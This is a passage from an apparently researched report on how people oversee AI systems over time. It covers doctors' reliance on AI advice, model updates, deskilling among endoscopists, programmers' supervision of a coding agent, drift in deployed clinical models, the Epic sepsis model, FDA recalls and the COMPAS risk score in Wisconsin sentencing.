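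In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured good and bad reliance separately. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 of their right ones to wrong.

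Doctors switched to CORA's answer 64.3 per cent of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. Doctors who thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible anyway. But the doctors who thought they saw support had looked at the sources, so telling people to check more will not always protect them.

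Specialists are sometimes good at resisting AI errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 in which a pathologist's diagnosis got worse because they adopted the model's error. The errors in this trial were the model's own, whereas the researchers in Pakistan designed theirs, so a rate measured with one set of errors may not hold for another.

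### How checking changes with repetition

These trials show that people follow faulty advice, but they don't show whether people follow it more as they get used to a system. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) argues for studying repeated use, because people carry expectations from one task into the next.

The most direct test comes from Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

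That steep fall happened within a single session, so tiredness or boredom could explain it just as well as growing trust could. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little at stake. Anthropic published the result in support of a commercial decision to let an automatic check replace most of the prompts by default.

Seeing an AI system make errors can lead people to rely on it less. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports an experiment in which people bet money on whether an AI system's answers were right. They bet less after the system had made mistakes with high confidence. More of these mistakes lowered trust further, but the effect levelled off as the number rose from one to nine. People later got better again at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they kept betting cautiously and so earned less. Trust therefore depends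 on the errors people see, which may not be representative of the errors the system makes.

### When an update changes the errors

With experience, people can learn where a system tends to fail and concentrate their checking there. An update can make that knowledge obsolete. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using an online game in which paid workers sorted objects with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, players could accept Marvin's answer or work it out themselves. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and working it out brought no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

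After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. For some players, Marvin now made only mistakes it would have made before, and these players did better than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin started making mistakes on objects it used to get right, and these teams did worse than they would have without the update.

A better model can lower a player's earnings because accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, while accepting a wrong one loses 16. A player who knows exactly when the old model errs accepts its answers on 80 per cent of objects, all of them right, and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the updated model errs on only 15 per cent of objects, but all of them are ones where the player trusts it. The player now accepts right answers on 65 per cent of objects and wrong ones on 15 per cent, and earns an average of 0.65 × 4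 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. Earnings recover only as the player learns the new pattern of errors.

Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score for updates:

C = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more examples were better, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised the scores. Some of this improvement came with little loss of accuracy, though very high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

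The score is less informative for accurate models. Suppose the referral hospital's old model got 96 per cent of letters right and the new one gets 98 per cent right. Even if the new model's errors are all ones the old model didn't make, both models are right on the same 94 per cent of letters, and C is 94/96, or about 0.98. Despite the high score, a doctor who had learned to check letters about hearts closely could now be checking entirely the wrong letters. The hospital would learn more from a list of the new errors, sorted by type of letter.

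People can't be relied on to notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs over eight rounds, using search results from either a 2017 or a 2021 face-recognition model. The older model returned 378 results on average and the newer one 20. After every round but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed. They were right 48.9 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. They reported a change 57 per cent of the time when the model had changed and 62 per cent of the time when it had not. Most rounds used a new photograph, which made comparison harder, but a doctor who reads a different referral letter each time has the same difficulty.

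Participants rated the newer model as more accurate, so they noticed some difference in quality, but they could not say when the model had changed. Earlier studies summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) suggest that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, and that even a brief notice of an update can help restore trust after a failure. When a supplier updates its model without telling users, they keep checking for the old model's errors.

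### Colonoscopies without AI

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, too short to show the staff turnover and loss of skills that years of use can bring. In the trials with planted errors, mistakes were also far more common than they usually are in practice. Doctors who find one error in the first three cases have reason to be suspicious of the fourth, but they would get little such warning from a system that is wrong once in 50 cases. Records from real workplaces avoid these problems.

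The best-known example is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of bowel examinations at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced software for spotting growths, which was then active on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

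The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, it fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 before the software arrived to 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, no higher than before anyone used the software, but someone comparing only the days after it arrived would conclude that it raised detection by about 3 points.

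Other changes may explain some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations at the four centres rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the patients from the waiting list may have had fewer growths to find. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the lack of data on examination times important and doubts that the adjustments removed all the differences between the groups. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so if doctors did miss more growths, these may have been mainly less serious ones.

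A Norwegian trial with a different design found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
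|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors included a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The measure also leaves out smaller polyps, which the Polish study could count.

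Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI makes doctors look less carefully only while they expect its help, the effect could disappear once they stop using it. That would be more plausible than doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience permanently losing skill within three months. A Japanese team led by Okumura found that detection without AI held steady over three years, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide a decline.

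This evidence does not establish what happens to doctors after a decade of using AI, or to those who train with it from the start. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of lost skill in clinicians and found only the Polish study.

### How programmers supervise coding agents

Usage records from programmers show supervision changing form as well as declining. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

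Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That could be better supervision, since people who read a whole result may notice problems that they would miss by checking each command separately. Anthropic's later usage data also fit this view, as users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed.

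The interruption figures are weaker evidence than they look. An agent that doesn't have to wait for approval may work longer in each turn, so users may interrupt more often per turn without interrupting more often per hour. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The news site The Decoder interpreted the same data less favourably, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

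The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product, since people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust it from the beginning. New users start with manual approval as the default, and some may only later discover how to turn it off. Anthropic adds that programmers can test and compare code before releasing it. People may supervise differently in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

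People also supervised harder work less. In data from Anthropic's business customers, humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the records sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The difference need not reflect complacency, since approving every step of a long task is impractical, but it means people check less on the tasks that are hardest to judge.

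### When checking less is justified

Checking can prevent errors, but it can also introduce them when people overrule right answers. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, checking reduces the error rate by

error rate × share of errors caught − (1 − error rate) × share of right answers overruled

Suppose doctors catch half of a model's errors and wrongly overrule 1 per cent of its right answers. If the model is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, checking removes about 2 errors per 100 cases and introduces about 1. If the model's error rate falls to 2 per cent, checking removes and introduces about 1 error each per 100 cases, so it has almost no net benefit. Checking would be more beneficial for referral letters, where treating a routine patient as urgent usually does less harm than treating an urgent patient as routine.

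Some evidence suggests that people already overrule AI too often. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as questioning the patient, so the result doesn't mean that a hospital could do without doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together again did not clearly outperform AI alone.

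The dermatology experiment supports the same conclusion. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. Doctors were right 82.6 per cent of the time with its help, so they would have scored higher by always copying it. But always copying would have turned 48 right answers into wrong ones, twice as many as actually changed that way. Whether always copying is better depends on how serious those 48 mistakes would be.

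People may also check less because an automatic check catches more than they do. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six. Keeping the prompts to humans as a second safeguard would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often either method would stop a harmless one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

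### Telling earned reliance from unearned

Relying on an AI system enough to check it less is justified only when measurements show that the remaining errors are rare or mild enough, and when people can still do the checking that matters. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The increased reliance looks justified, although the company's own model judged which tasks had succeeded.

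A direct way to measure how many errors people catch is to plant some. The referral hospital could change the model's label on five letters a week among those that doctors read. If nobody caught a change, the hospital would reverse it before it affected a patient. If doctors caught 54 of 60 over 12 weeks, the hospital could estimate their catch rate at 90 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 80 to 95 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones and be rare enough not to make doctors more careful than usual. This method can't measure anything in letters that nobody reads, so the hospital needs a random audit for those.

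How often people overrule the system is easier to measure, but it means little without the error rate. Suppose two hospitals each use a model to process 4,000 letters a week. At both, the model gets 80 letters wrong and doctors overrule it 80 times.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors corrected | 72 | 8 |
| Right answers wrongly overruled | 8 | 72 |
| Total overrides | 80 | 80 |
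| Errors remaining | 16 | 144 |

Both have an override rate of 2 per cent, but the second has nine times as many errors left and would have done better to accept every label. To tell them apart, someone has to establish the right answer for a sample of accepted and overruled letters. Without that sample, a low override rate can still reveal a problem if the number of model errors is known. If doctors overrule 4 letters a week and an audit shows that the model gets 80 wrong, they are catching at most 5 per cent of its errors. The 97 per cent approval rate in Claude Code doesn't by itself show that users were careless, since nearly all the commands may have been safe. The planted commands are stronger evidence that people missed dangerous ones.

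A trial of working without the system measures whether people can still do the job. The hospital could have doctors sort a random batch of letters each month with the model's labels hidden, then compare the results with those from before launch. The Polish and Norwegian studies suggest running the trial both while doctors are using the model on other days and after a longer break from it, because the results may differ. The hospital also needs to record results separately for staff who joined after launch.

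Doctors could then see the model's labels and revise their decisions, as in the dermatology experiment. That would show how often they accept good advice and resist bad advice. But *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see a recommendation also makes them less likely to over-rely on it. Doctors may therefore be more careful in this exercise than usual, so the hospital would still need planted errors to learn how they check in routine work.

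## How deployed systems perform over time and who measures it

An AI system can get worse in use even if nobody changes it. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. One predicted which hospital patients would need intensive care within a day, one predicted sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), one helped specialists reach a diagnosis, and one used scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. The systems' software, alert thresholds and intended uses stayed the same throughout.

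### Four systems that nobody changed

Kopanitsa compared results from before launch, the first six months of use and the period after that. An AUC of 0.5 means a system ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. The calibration slope, which is ideally 1, shows whether the predicted risks are the right size. When it is below 1, high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.

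| System | AUC before launch | First six months | Later | Slope before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The diagnostic system's AUC fell so little that chance could explain it, while the scan system's fell by 0.07. For the intensive care and sepsis systems, AUC fell by 0.01 in the first six months, but the calibration slope fell by 0.13, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have noticed almost no change. At a slope of 0.71, and with no other error, a predicted risk of 90 per cent corresponds to a real risk of about 83 per cent. Errors like this matter when staff act on every patient above a fixed score, because too many or too few patients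 will exceed it.

The most likely cause is that the systems increasingly ran on incomplete data. Recent vital signs, laboratory results and notes were more often missing when the intensive care and sepsis systems made their predictions. Calibration tended to be worse when more data were missing or late, but it had little connection with changes in patients' demographics. Hospitals can count missing inputs without waiting for patients' outcomes, so these counts could serve as an early warning. However, Kopanitsa's analysis shows only a correlation between missing or late data and worse calibration, and something else that changed in the same months could have caused both.

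The study excluded systems that the organisation had retrained or adjusted, so it shows how systems perform without maintenance. Because it covers a single organisation and doesn't name the products, other hospitals can't check whether their own systems have behaved the same way.

*Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a review of models that predict sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery, describes one model, GloSSI, whose performance stayed comparatively stable at other sites. Another, PERISCOPE, improved after developers adapted it to local data. These results show how the models performed across sites, not over time, but they suggest that some models need much less upkeep than others.

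### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies many US hospitals with their electronic patient records. In 2018, it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

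The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. About 7 per cent of the stays involved sepsis, so in 1,000 stays the model would flag roughly 190 patients, of whom 23 would have sepsis, and miss 47 others who had it.

The two sets of results differed partly because they were based on different definitions of sepsis. One of the researchers said in a University of Michigan statement that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the prescription may come too late to help.

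The first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests at other hospitals, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). None of this shows that the model's performance declined, since it may have been poor at Michigan from the first day. But it does show that adoption by hundreds of hospitals doesn't prove that a system works at any particular one.

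Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It learns from each hospital's records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The old version kept running silently for comparison. For each health system, the researchers found the alert threshold at which the new version caught 60 per cent of the cases they analysed.

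| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But the threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases varied between sites from 14 to 37, so if Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

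Wong and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Michigan and Oregon treat more complex patients and because sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. The last column reflects another limit, which is that the model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis before then. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan rather than 60.

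The researchers began collecting data as soon as each site switched versions, and at Emory they stopped after two months. The study is therefore good evidence that the update was an improvement, but it can't show whether the improvement lasts.

The Epic case also suggests that a system is hard to replace once people rely on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, without showing staff any alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, by Epic's own count.

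### When outcomes are late, missing or altered

In Kopanitsa's study, the correct answers needed to check a system's output took between one day and eight weeks to arrive, depending on the system. If the referral hospital had to wait eight weeks, its model would sort another 32,000 letters before anyone could check how it had sorted the first ones.

Sometimes the correct answer is never recorded. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so a case that both the model and the doctors overlooked didn't count as a miss. The alerts may also have influenced the count, because a doctor who sees one may order the tests and drugs that define a case. Both problems would make the model look better than it is. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the switch to the new version, which suggests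 that the new version's alerts had little extra effect on the count, but the older version's alerts could have influenced the earlier rate too.

Successful treatment distorts the figures in the opposite direction, because prevented cases look like false alarms. In the example of the blood-pressure model, 60 of the 100 alerts were right, but the records showed only 20. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose estimating the prevented cases and adding them back:

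corrected share of alerts that were right = P(D | A) − CE ÷ P(A)

Here D is the bad outcome, A is an alert, and CE is the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model caused. If the 100 flagged patients came from a total of 1,000, the 40 prevented cases make CE −0.04. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.60, which is the true figure.

A real hospital can't count the cases it prevented, so it has to estimate CE from the effect of the treatment:

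CE = effect after launch × share treated after launch − effect before launch × share treated before launch

If treatment lowers the risk by 40 percentage points, and the hospital treats 10 per cent of patients after launch and treated none before, CE is −0.4 × 0.1 = −0.04. The answer depends heavily on the estimated effect of treatment. If the hospital wrongly put the reduction at 50 points, it would conclude that 70 per cent of the alerts were right. To avoid such mistakes, it has to account for everything that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and no test can confirm that it has done so.

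Ansari and colleagues simulated a rise of 16 percentage points in the treatment rate and found that the uncorrected figures understated the share of cases caught by about 40 per cent and the share of alerts that were correct by about 65 per cent. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, but the simulations met the method's assumptions, which real data may not. The method also works only for systems that make one prediction per patient, whereas the Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

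A hospital could instead hide the model's output for a random group of patients and measure its accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes harder to defend once staff rely on the model, because the patients without it may get worse care. Such evidence is therefore easiest to collect before the system becomes part of normal work.

Even when the correct outcomes are known, measured performance depends on what evaluators count. At Michigan, 13 per cent of the patients flagged by the second version of Epic's model had sepsis at some point in their stay. But when the researchers judged each score separately, sepsis followed within four hours for only about 2 per cent of those above the threshold. The first figure is more useful for choosing which patients to watch during their stay, and the second for deciding whether a nurse should respond immediately to an alert.

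### What recalls reveal

Recalls and incident reports can reveal failures that nobody was measuring. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA. By November 2024, 60 of them had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these recalls. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

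About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4 per cent of devices had a recall in their first year. The share then grew by about 1.6 percentage points a year over the next two years and by 0.9 over the two after that. This suggests that many recalls concern faults that were there at launch. Later decline could still be common, because a device that slowly gets worse may give nobody a clear reason to recall it. The study also leaves out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so a supplier's quiet fix to its model would not appear in the figures.

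Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43, typically after about 15 months. They compared the recalls with problem reports in the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries. Reports about how people used a device had one of the strongest links with recall, and companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports. After adjustment, these devices had about 3.3 times the recall rate of the other devices, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7, so the data don't quite rule out there being no link.

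Many of these recalls may have had little to do with AI, since companies had recalled 12 per cent of the products that combined software with hardware but only 2 per cent of those that were software alone. The researchers also found no matching report in either database for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, although some reports may have used names that their search didn't find.

### Incident counts without a count of uses

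The FDA's database of problem reports is a poor guide to which AI medical devices are risky. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Nearly two-thirds concerned just two products, a machine that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood sugar. These products may be worse than others, or they may have more users, or their makers may report problems more diligently. The database can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't record how often people use each device.

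The reports also lack basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 32 per cent gave no date, and 73 per cent didn't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports were classified under "death", but according to the text of both, there was no sign that the device was involved. Drift fits none of the database's categories of malfunction, injury and death. If a model's miss rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, each miss still looks like an ordinary mistake to the person who sees it.

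*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often treat data collected to satisfy a regulator as if it were designed to compare systems. California required self-driving car companies to report how often their test vehicles left automated mode and how many miles they drove. But each company chose its own roads and testing strategy, so a low rate might reflect easy roads. US federal crash reports don't include miles driven, so a company with more cars can have more crashes even if its cars are safer.

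Better comparisons need data that often only the operator has. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers. Waymo's mileage records made the study possible, but Waymo has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making such a comparison first state what they are measuring, how much use the data cover and under what conditions, who collected the data, and what the system is being compared with. They have not tested whether this leads to better decisions.

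An empty incident register can still be informative if the number of uses is known. The referral hospital's model sorts about 208,000 letters a year. If staff report every case of harm and the register shows none in a year, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 69,000. If staff report only one case in ten, the limit rises to about 1 in 7,000. If the reporting rate is unknown, an empty register could mean that the system is safe or that nobody is reporting.

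### What hospitals say they measure

The American Hospital Association (2026) regularly surveys US hospitals about their information technology, and its latest form again includes questions about AI. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs* (2025). About 65 per cent of hospitals (1,696, according to MedTech Dive) used predictive models. Of these, 61 per cent had evaluated their models' accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to do such evaluations, according to a University of Minnesota summary.

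Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models that predict risks for inpatients than models for billing. This gap in oversight is growing, because billing was the fastest-growing use in the American Hospital Association's next survey. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2024.

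The 2024 survey was the first to cover checks after launch. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 79 per cent said they had evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after putting them into use, and 58 per cent said they had done so for most or all. Another 18 per cent didn't know. Thirty-eight per cent of independent hospitals checked most or all of their models, compared with 62 per cent of those in a larger group.

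These figures probably overstate how much continuous monitoring goes on. The question combined "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital could answer yes whether it checked a model every week or only once, a month after launch. The survey didn't cover what the hospital measured or whether anyone acted on the result. The person answering was usually the head of information technology, who may be responsible for those checks.

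The response rate was 58 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2024. Statisticians weighted the answers to correct for differences in hospital size, location and other features, but hospitals with good monitoring may still have been more likely to reply. If about half of the hospitals with AI answered, the true share that check most or all of their models could in principle be between 30 and 80 per cent, depending on what the rest do.

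Monitoring in radiology, however, is often manual and ad hoc, with staff reacting to complaints or reviewing old cases, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026). Only about 9 per cent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with plans for surveillance after launch, according to figures from Dolin and colleagues cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*. This doesn't contradict the survey, since hospitals can check products that came without such plans, but it means they often have to work out for themselves what to measure.

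Suppliers also provide little evidence on whether patients benefit, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) indicates. Newer kinds of AI may not get closer scrutiny. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that hospitals with the most robust evaluation practices were slower to adopt generative AI, so many early users may be hospitals that evaluate AI less thoroughly.

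### Who can see what

No single organisation can see everything it needs to judge a system. Vadlamani and colleagues compare different auditors' access. A supplier's own staff can examine the model and its training data, while outside researchers can usually only send it inputs and study the outputs. Regulators and independent auditors tend to have a level of access between these two. Users see failures that none of the others would think to test for, but they see only one case at a time.

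Vadlamani and colleagues also argue that an audit should estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, instead of just passing or failing it. Suppose the referral hospital will accept an error rate of up to 3 per cent, and doctors find 10 errors in a random sample of 400 letters. The measured rate of 2.5 per cent is under the limit, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.5 per cent, so the model's true error rate could easily be over it. The hospital could check more letters or accept the uncertainty, but it should make that choice knowingly.

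Automation can also remove measurements that a hospital used to get from routine work. When two radiologists read the same X-ray, their disagreements reveal mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that hospitals lose this check if an AI system reports normal X-rays alone, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of those X-rays. Re-reading takes up some of the time the system was meant to save, so a hospital needs to account for that time before deciding to let the system work alone.

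## Cases in which use grew beyond what was approved

An organisation can measure a system's accuracy carefully and still not notice that people now use it for another purpose, or on far more cases than anyone assessed. Court judgments and official inquiries record how this happened with a risk score in Wisconsin, a debt-recovery scheme in Australia and a model for checking benefit claims in the Netherlands.

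### COMPAS: from treatment plans to sentencing

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help US corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment, according to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). COMPAS rates the risk that someone will reoffend from one to ten by comparing them with a group of other offenders, and separately identifies needs such as housing or treatment for addiction.

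When judges pass sentence, they also have to punish in proportion to the crime, and a forecast of reoffending doesn't help with that. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Tim Brennan, one of the tool's two designers, testified in 2013 that he had wanted to stay away from the courts but "gradually softened" as he realised how many decisions courts make.

In 2012, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections adopted COMPAS statewide and began attaching its scores to the reports judges read before sentencing. The department and the counties completed more than 250,000 assessments in about four years, according to the department's *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016). That total covers every use of the tool, so it doesn't show how many sentences the scores affected.

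COMPAS risk scores affected at least one prison sentence. In 2013, a prosecutor recommended a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and Zilly's lawyer agreed. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, rejected the deal and imposed two years in prison. On appeal, after hearing testimony from Tim Brennan, a developer of COMPAS, the judge cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score.

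That hearing gave clear reason to reassess the tool, because a designer had testified that he had not built it for sentencing and a judge had said that it changed a sentence. The corrections department could have stopped attaching scores until someone had tested them for use in sentencing. It later stopped, but only while the state's Supreme Court considered the case of another defendant, Eric Loomis.

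Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, citing Loomis's high risk score, his record and the seriousness of the crime. Yet the report containing the score warned against using it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula that Northpointe kept secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly took his gender into account.

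In July 2016, the court ruled against him but limited how judges may use the scores. A score may help a judge divert a low-risk offender from prison, set the conditions of probation or assess whether someone can live safely under supervision. It may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Every report with a score must carry written warnings, including warnings that Northpointe built COMPAS for corrections staff and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

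These limits are hard to apply. When a judge concludes that an offender can't live safely under supervision, the usual alternative is prison, so a score that influences the decision about supervision also influences the decision to imprison. A judge who lists enough other reasons can satisfy the rule whether or not the score was decisive. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that her court had not understood how COMPAS worked and had refused a brief from Northpointe that might have helped.

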